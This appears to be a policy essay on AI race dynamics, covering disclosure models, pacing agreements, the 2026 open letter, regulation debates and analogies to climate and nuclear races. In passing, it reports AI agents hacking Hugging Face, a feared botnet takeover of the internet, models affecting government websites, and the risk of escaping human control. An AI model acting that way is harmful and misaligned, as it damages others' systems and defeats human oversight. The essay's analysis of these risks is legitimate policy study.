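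Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, where µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7, and the stronger team wins with a 20% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

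But disclosure makes the race safer if the weaker team's capability is 0.4. When each team knows only its own capability, the leader still runs a 20% risk because it doesn't know how far ahead it is. When both capabilities are public, the leader knows it is ahead by 1.2 and can be completely safe.

The table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have, using the paper's formulas.

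| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Risk if no capability is known | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but additional information does not always make the race more dangerous. When enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1, the race is safer if teams can see each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that more information increases the danger therefore oversimplifies their results.

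Public information does the most relative harm when capability matters a lot. With µ at 4 and enmity at 1, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2. The winner's capability is below 2 only if both teams' are, which happens 25% of the time. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is within 1 of it, however capable both are, which happens 44% of the time.

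In 2013, the paper could plausibly compare AI researchers to teams that didn't know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Today's developers can test their own models on hundreds of benchmarks, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns, where the effect of disclosure depends on the circumstances.

The result also depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, the team with even the smallest lead always wins, and only the winner builds the AI. Teams can't improve their capability, so they can get ahead only by giving up safety. Each team chooses its safety level once, and teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement to avoid the race.

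### When disclosure lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the smallest lead is decisive. In their model, two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and the state that is behind can still win by luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is:

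P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends mainly on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness and enmity are both high. As decisiveness falls, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, so even close rivals become more careful and disclosure makes the race safer. In an example with high enmity, this switch happens at an m of about 6. As in the earlier model, states that don't even know their own capability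 are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest it is low early in a technology's development and rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists from rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the US could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take to build. It drastically increased funding and moved ahead despite safety concerns.

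This suggests another way AI trend information could do harm. A government that sees a smooth curve linking compute spending to better models may conclude that extra spending will reliably buy a lead, even though the curve doesn't show who is ahead. The race then seems more decisive, which in this model makes states less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly warn about hype. The best protection is probably to publish the uncertainty as prominently as the curve, since exaggerating the trend would increase the danger needlessly.

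### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is a well-known case of a country racing to close a rival's lead that didn't exist. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as an attempt to convince the US that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The US responded by building its own as fast as it could.

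In 1961, the US learned, in large part from spy satellite photographs, that its estimates of Soviet missile strength were wrong. By then the US had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly revealed its true strength. But it had little reason to, since it was bluffing because it was weak. This kind of information will often have to come from someone other than the country that is behind.

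The US kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, and it built over 95% of them after learning this. By the time the photographs arrived, the programme probably had money and political support that no longer depended on a Soviet lead. A country that wants to stay ahead also has no obvious reason to stop when it learns that it is ahead.

Accurate information can even start a race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the US underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the US satellite programme. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The US made its programme a priority again and launched its first satellite within four months.

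Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can happen, not how often they do. The missile race also fits the model imperfectly, because its main danger was war, not an accident during development.

### Rivals who can agree to slow down

The models discussed so far leave out agreements, which are the best reason to think measurement could make a race safer. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to pause if their competitors did too. A company with this preference still needs to know whether its competitors have really paused.

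*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

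The firms can either race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. If the hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, the results are:

- Pacing can sustain itself if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).
- Racing can sustain itself if λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

For example, suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half. The firms race if the hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, racing is unstable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept going. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do.

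In that middle range, measurement can be crucial. Suppose firms can't see a rival's models until it releases them, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly returns to full speed then gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the lag is six months and g is one half, the lead is three months of work at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing at intermediate levels of danger can survive only if the lag is short enough. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten it. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, which showed that outsiders can get this kind of access. But it studied one company, and rivals saw only a redacted report.

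Even in this model, measurement doesn't always help. Firms race if the danger is low enough, however well they can see each other. If it is high enough, they can pace themselves however late their information about each other arrives.

More transparency can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. Fast enough detection prevents this. But at intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in detection could keep firms from stopping early, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. A much larger improvement would lead them to stop early again.

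Countries face a deadline as well. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between two leading AI powers holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As that time gets shorter, they need more monitoring, which may eventually cost more than they are willing to pay. The deadline comes sooner if the countries have similar capabilities. Cheaper monitoring would postpone it, so it may be worth developing the tools before there is an agreement to monitor. The 1972 agreement between the US and the Soviet Union to limit their missiles is a precedent, since each country relied on its own satellites and other surveillance to check on the other.

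Monitors also need to measure the right thing. Five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) argues that the accord won't slow the race because each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

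In Gan's main scenario, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to use a quarter of its compute for safety research lowers that chance to about 54%. Holding all three to the same limit on the share of compute they use to make models more capable lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, so the exact results mean little. But the comparison suggests that inspectors who check only safety work could miss most of what makes a race dangerous.

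Gan also finds that companies would slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, since no company could then get ahead. Publishing scores is different because it shows who is winning without helping anyone catch up. In practice, companies would probably publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

### Which measurements help?

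Information about who is ahead, and by how much, is the most likely to do harm. In the models, disclosure is most dangerous when competitors are close in ability and have a lot to gain from winning, which is true of the leading AI companies. Disclosing a large gap may not calm a race. In a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, larger gaps reduce the risk when enmity is low but increase it when enmity is high.

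Real people who fall behind may also take more risks rather than give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied.

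Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when they were behind, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned either analysis in advance. Setbacks in the game also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

A public ranking such as the Epoch Capabilities Index probably does little harm among the companies themselves, because they can test each other's released models. They would learn much more from scores for unreleased models. Governments often know less about foreign rivals, so correcting an exaggerated fear of another country's lead could do a lot of good, especially before a build-up starts. But an organisation that publishes honest data may find that the rival really is close.

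Information about absolute danger, such as how likely a model is to escape human control, can support restraint by showing rivals that they would all lose from a disaster, but it can also weaken restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, firms that learned the hazard was 0.4 and not 0.7 could no longer sustain pacing. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a risk small enough for them to accept could still be far too large for the public. People may also pay less attention to the size of a risk than to their rivals. In the experiment, raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe option.

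Some evidence of danger is also useful to people who want to cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. A report that AI can break into power grids may persuade a government to protect them, but attackers can also learn from it what to try, and rival states can learn what they could build. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the technical details only to people who can fix the weakness.

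The case is strongest for information about whether rivals are keeping to an agreement. It can make restraint possible among companies or countries that want to slow down but don't trust each other. It is useful only once an agreement exists, and it has to arrive quickly enough for the others to respond. Most published charts of AI progress don't meet those conditions, though data on large computing clusters comes closer than benchmark scores.

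Checking compliance can also reveal who is ahead, since an inspector who measures a company's best internal model learns how good it is. Inspectors could reveal less by reporting only whether each company is within the agreed limit and keeping the measurements confidential.

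## Why do informed decision-makers still fail to act?

In the models of companies racing to build AI, a firm can know exactly how dangerous its work is and still refuse to slow down. The events of 2026 tested whether real companies and governments behave the same way. The leaders of frontier AI companies could see unreleased AI systems and internal data that outsiders got late, in redacted form or not at all. If a lack of information were the main obstacle to safer decisions, these leaders should have been the first to make them.

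New evidence did change some minds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

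OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. But eleven weeks later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Powerful people had believed the information and called for a change of course, but that wasn't enough to bring about either.

### The July letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon passed 1,200. The signers included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

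Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an open letter by frontier lab employees, who warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

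The signatories named coordination as the obstacle, and public charts of AI progress do little to solve it. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, wanted more public data and argued that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information they need. But he added that transparency alone wouldn't solve an international race.

Most employees did not sign the letter. By one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Some of the others may not have seen the letter in time or may have worried about their jobs, so these figures don't measure how many disagreed. The signers also wanted different things. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI at all, while another wanted the world to have the option of an indefinite ban.

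An international agreement followed in November, but it was weak. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken its promises.

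The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google's absence is hard to blame on ignorance, because almost 200 of its employees had signed the July letter. Three weeks after the Call, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis also endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The US had refused to sign an earlier declaration in Paris in February 2025, when Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. More data on AI progress wouldn't answer that objection, because it is about the harm from regulation.

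### Interests that gain from the present course

A more accurate estimate of a danger may not change what a company does if most of the harm would fall on others. As an invented example, suppose that slowing down for a year would cost a company $20 billion in lost business and cut the chance of a global catastrophe by one percentage point. If the company is worth $500 billion and would lose all of it in the catastrophe, slowing down saves it an expected $5 billion. A selfish company would therefore carry on, even if it knew the one-point figure exactly. It would slow down only if doing so cut the risk by more than four points. If the catastrophe would cost everyone else $100 trillion, the one-point cut would save them an expected $1 trillion, but the company wouldn't receive that money.

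Anthropic's policy shows the pressure on a company that takes the danger seriously. In 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had made little progress on safety.

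Better measurement could have helped with the unclear tests, so a lack of information was part of the problem, but it would have done nothing about competitors. Critics didn't accept Anthropic's reasons for the February decision. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited that decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

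By then Anthropic had begun making small sacrifices on its own. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The difference roughly indicates how much more a company will accept if its rivals must do the same. Investors didn't seem to mind the smaller sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

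A long AI slowdown would affect many more people than the owners of AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A politician who slows AI down might therefore shrink voters' pensions immediately, while voters would never see any disaster the slowdown prevented.

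### Whose warning counts?

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, is one of the best-informed opponents of new rules. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought it necessary. He argued that they could avoid creating superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he rejected an antitrust exemption, which he thought would let them "form a cartel", and an approval process for new models. He argued that product liability, the threat of lawsuits over harmful products, already gave companies a reason to be careful.

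Amodei's November essay proposed much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- risk assessments that companies must carry out
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one
- limits on the overall pace of frontier AI, with government power to block training or releases

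Sacks called this "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that big companies can absorb these fixed costs, but that the costs don't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. A $5 million audit is 0.05% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three months, but half the yearly budget of a startup that spends $10 million. A law could exempt small developers, and California's exempts them from some of its duties. Safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

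The rules could be necessary even if they would help Anthropic. An honest airline and a greedy one might both support safety inspections that new competitors can't afford. Amodei also accepts part of Sacks's argument. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but thinks liability isn't enough without regulation. This is probably because a lawsuit can't recover more than a company is worth, and no court could hear one after a large enough catastrophe.

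Sacks and Amodei also disagree about the facts. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Evidence could settle part of this dispute, but the companies with the best evidence have a stake in how people react to it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

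Under Bayes' rule, this suspicion can make a warning uninformative. In the earlier worked example, a report that warned in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones raised an office's estimate of the probability of danger from 0.25 to 0.57. If officials believe a company would issue the same warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, their estimate stays at 0.25 and ignoring the warning is rational.

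Members of both parties had such doubts. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes Republican senator Bernie Moreno, who complained in a letter of Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary", and Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, who said that billionaires can't be trusted to keep people safe. White House officials were annoyed that Amodei had attended a meeting with President Trump in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8, and says it did so once its reviews were complete.

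This gives independent organisations a chance to persuade decision-makers, because a warning carries more weight when it comes from someone with nothing to gain. But people can also dispute their independence, as when Sacks questioned whether METR was really independent of the companies it evaluates.

### Disagreement over acceptable risk

People who agree on every probability can still want different policies. The office in the worked example had a threshold of 1/3, which is the cost of preparing (2) divided by the loss that preparing prevents (6).

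Now suppose a second official thinks preparing would also delay new medicines, and so puts the cost of preparing at 5. That official's threshold is 5/6. If both officials believe the probability is one half, the first will prepare and the second won't, and neither has made a mistake. A new report will lead them to the same decision only if it moves their shared estimate above 5/6 or below 1/3.

People who know about AI's risks can still support developing it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He therefore wants to slow AI down without pausing it. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, puts the chance of a bad outcome at 15% but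 on balance supports faster development.

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI may cause human extinction. He describes experts as divided between those who see a 2% to 20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. Soares finds risks of this size intolerable. He argues that if engineers disagreed like this about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and that even the lower estimates would be reason enough.

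Better forecasts can't settle how much danger is worth accepting for a cure, or whether a company should be allowed to impose that danger on people who never agreed. But they can show people that their disagreement is about values, which may keep them from arguing about dates.

### How AI became partisan

Information also stops changing votes when a subject becomes part of party identity. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, examines how AI began to become a partisan issue in US state politics. The researchers surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over four laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

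Most of the legislators (65%) thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed much more about how to regulate it and about uses of AI that involved older disputes.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
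| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. But the four case studies show the same pattern. In 2019, an Idaho bill would have required developers to show that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias. Some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule letting the public inspect the software's documents. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

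In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of applicants. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

These legislators had enough facts about AI, but their response depended on whether a bill concerned a new problem, such as secret software, or an old one on which their party already had a position. Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on light rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus", because some Republicans may have supported these rules to prevent stronger ones, while some Democrats saw them as a first step.

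Researchers may be able to delay the partisan split. All six academics who testified on a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition in 2022 supported it, and it won more Republican support than the insurance bill, on which no academics had testified. The bills differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the testimony won the extra support. But legislators of both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific questions about AI's ethics or national security, so organisations that measure AI have good reason to protect a reputation for being nonpartisan.

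Party leaders may also see little to gain from talking about AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about AI, automation and jobs. Among those who read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, though only 24% knew roughly how a chatbot works. But reading an optimistic or balanced political statement made people about three percentage points less willing to sign a petition. The researchers think such results help explain why politicians hesitated to campaign on AI.

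That hesitation has since faded. In October 2026, Democratic senator Chris Murphy told Curi that his party should "go on offense" over AI companies' political money and data centres. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh. They could then bring an AI bill to a vote, but it would still need a Republican president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A bill closely tied to Democratic campaigns could have trouble getting either.

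### Too few people to act

A government can know what it should do but lack the staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit models for testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would run the tests. It couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it hadn't finished by a deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would bind developers only in proportion to the center's capacity.

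Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the center can finish only 12 tests in time. Developers would then release eight models without a completed test, even though the government knew about all 20. The European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit could face a similar problem. More outside reports might make this worse, because the same few specialists would have to read them.

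Money can fix a shortage of staff more easily than a conflict of values, but staffing is also a partisan issue. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

Legislatures are also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The US government moved faster when it relied on promises. Within three weeks of Amodei's September essay, the president and the companies agreed to the White House accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But the standards are voluntary, and a board that small will depend on other people to do the testing.

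### How much evidence is enough?

People who would rather not act can cite doubt as a respectable reason to wait. The tobacco industry deliberately encouraged such doubt. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, when the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong.

However, doubt about AI is often honest. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but good evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent the damage.

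Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 20 researchers who include both AI enthusiasts and critics, addressed this problem in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They want policy to draw on scientific understanding and systematic analysis, and to help produce evidence faster. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for faults. They also acknowledge that elections, interest groups and the media shape policy, so good evidence alone won't determine it.

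Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that governments systematically neglect some risks when they demand a high standard of proof. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened will always have the least evidence. Companies also control much of the evidence about their own products. The paper describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation.

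The worked example shows how long a high standard of proof can delay action. An office that starts with an estimate of 0.25 should prepare after a single warning. If the law required 95% certainty, the office would need three warnings in a row, even if their errors were independent, because its estimate would be 0.84 after the second and just over 0.95 after the third. With one report a year, the office would start preparing two years late.

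A low standard of evidence also has drawbacks. The EU set its compute threshold when little evidence existed, and more than two years later the Commission still had not committed to updating it, though its own outside experts had recommended a change.

The two papers' recommendations overlap more than their titles suggest. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell list 15 goals for regulation that would produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that governments should start with these, and Bommasani and colleagues support several similar measures. The two groups still disagree about what a government should do about a serious but poorly understood danger while it waits for that evidence.

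How much proof a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. A duty to report incidents is a small burden and easy to repeal, so a plausible risk should be enough to justify it. Blocking a company from training a model is a much larger burden and should require more proof. By this standard, Congress could already adopt the first three parts of Amodei's proposal, which would mainly produce evidence, while it debates the speed limits. Such measures may also be easier to pass. In the survey of state legislators, 45% supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, with no significant difference between the parties. But legislators might treat the reports as a substitute for deciding what to do about them.

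### What climate science achieved

Climate policy has a much longer record of what happens after experts agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research for governments, much as the International AI Safety Report does. In the first IPCC report, in 1990, scientists wrote that they were certain human activity was increasing greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. They calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to stop the gas from building up further. According to the Global Carbon Project, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024.

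The information still achieved a lot. Governments signed a climate treaty within two years that set up regular emissions reporting, and in 2015 they agreed in Paris on a common temperature goal. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with forecasts of 3°C to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris agreement. The IPCC's work wasn't the only cause, since cheaper solar panels also helped, but governments had subsidised solar power partly because of climate change.

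Some failures to act had little to do with ignorance. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. Senators of both parties objected to the costs and worried about foreign competitors. American opponents of an AI slowdown make a similar argument when they point to China.

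The oil company Exxon knew more about global warming than most governments did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63% to 83% of the warming forecasts its scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Meanwhile, the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. Leaders of AI companies have been much more open about the danger of their products, which makes the public better informed, but they have kept building them.

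Britain cut the greenhouse gas emissions produced on its territory by about half between 1990 and 2023, more than most countries did, although some of its manufacturing moved abroad. One likely reason is that the Climate Change Act 2008 makes the government consider climate evidence regularly. The government must set legally binding limits on emissions years in advance, an independent committee reports on progress every year, and ministers have to respond. An AI law could similarly require a government to answer a yearly report on AI abilities and explain any decision not to act.

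Governments can act before the science is settled. In 1987, they agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the hole over Antarctica. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. With climate change, governments had strong evidence but faced the cost of changing how the whole economy used energy.

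As with the ozone problem, a few companies do most of the work in frontier AI, so a regulator knows whom to watch. The cost of restraint is closer to that in climate change, because the companies have no safer product that would earn them as much. Frontier AI also leaves less time to act than either problem. Policymakers have had more than 35 years to respond to the IPCC's first report on climate change, while Amodei's warning about the botnet concerned the next 6 to 12 months.

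## Is this a good use of money and talent compared with the alternatives?

Governments and companies can know a lot about AI and still not act, so donors who want to make AI safer might do better to fund something other than information. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, which is about $240,000 per employee including non-salary costs. Anthropic now spends $5 million on computing and infrastructure in a little over an hour.

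Epoch raised $10.3 million the same year, about twice what it spent. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an older list of larger donations to Epoch, includes about $13.2 million from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2024. Later grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, bring the funder's total to about $44 million.

Marcus Abramovitch's 2026 essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that the effective altruism movement has put nearly $100 million into forecasting. This total covers many years and many organisations. It includes tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute, along with money for forecasting websites, training, software and a programming language. Neither this figure nor Epoch's $5 million is a good guide to the cost of AI trend information. The $100 million includes some work unrelated to AI, and Abramovitch does not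 list Epoch among the organisations funded. Epoch's $5 million leaves out METR, the Forecasting Research Institute and the government institutes.

### The dispute over forecasting

Abramovitch, a critic of forecasting, was the top trader for about a year on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. He argued that people should start with a problem and then look for a tool to solve it. He thought supporters of forecasting had started with the tool, as blockchain enthusiasts did, and then looked for decisions it might improve.

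He also thought this much money should have produced visible results. The results of other causes the movement supports include hens freed from cages, about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that passed or nearly passed. He saw little sign that any forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Donors sometimes defend speculative grants by arguing that one big success can make up for many failures, but he replied that this works only if they stop funding the failures. He suspected that forecasting kept its funding because people in the movement enjoy it.

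Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, answered that much of its influence was confidential. Besides its work on AI companies' safeguards, the institute had advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and British agencies. His one public example was that results from the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired Coefficient Giving to invite grant applications for better benchmarks. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving's announcement cites the tournament.

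Rosenberg thought it was fairer to compare the institute with think tanks, or with Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems. Such work has many readers, but few of them report what they did with it. Rosenberg conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream", and was unsure whether it would have enough impact in future.

The benchmark grants are a real, publicly documented decision, which is more than most organisations in this field can show. But in this case, information led to more information. Whether the grants made AI safer depends on how people use the new benchmarks, and AI developers can use them too.

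Several participants in the debate pointed out that influence is not always beneficial. One considered the AI companies' safety policies weak or ignored, and thought the institute might have made them worse. This critic thought the tournament's superforecasters had given an absurdly low chance of human extinction from AI, about 1%. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work on these policies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. This answers the specific charge, but both groups could still be wrong, as they were about the pace of AI progress.

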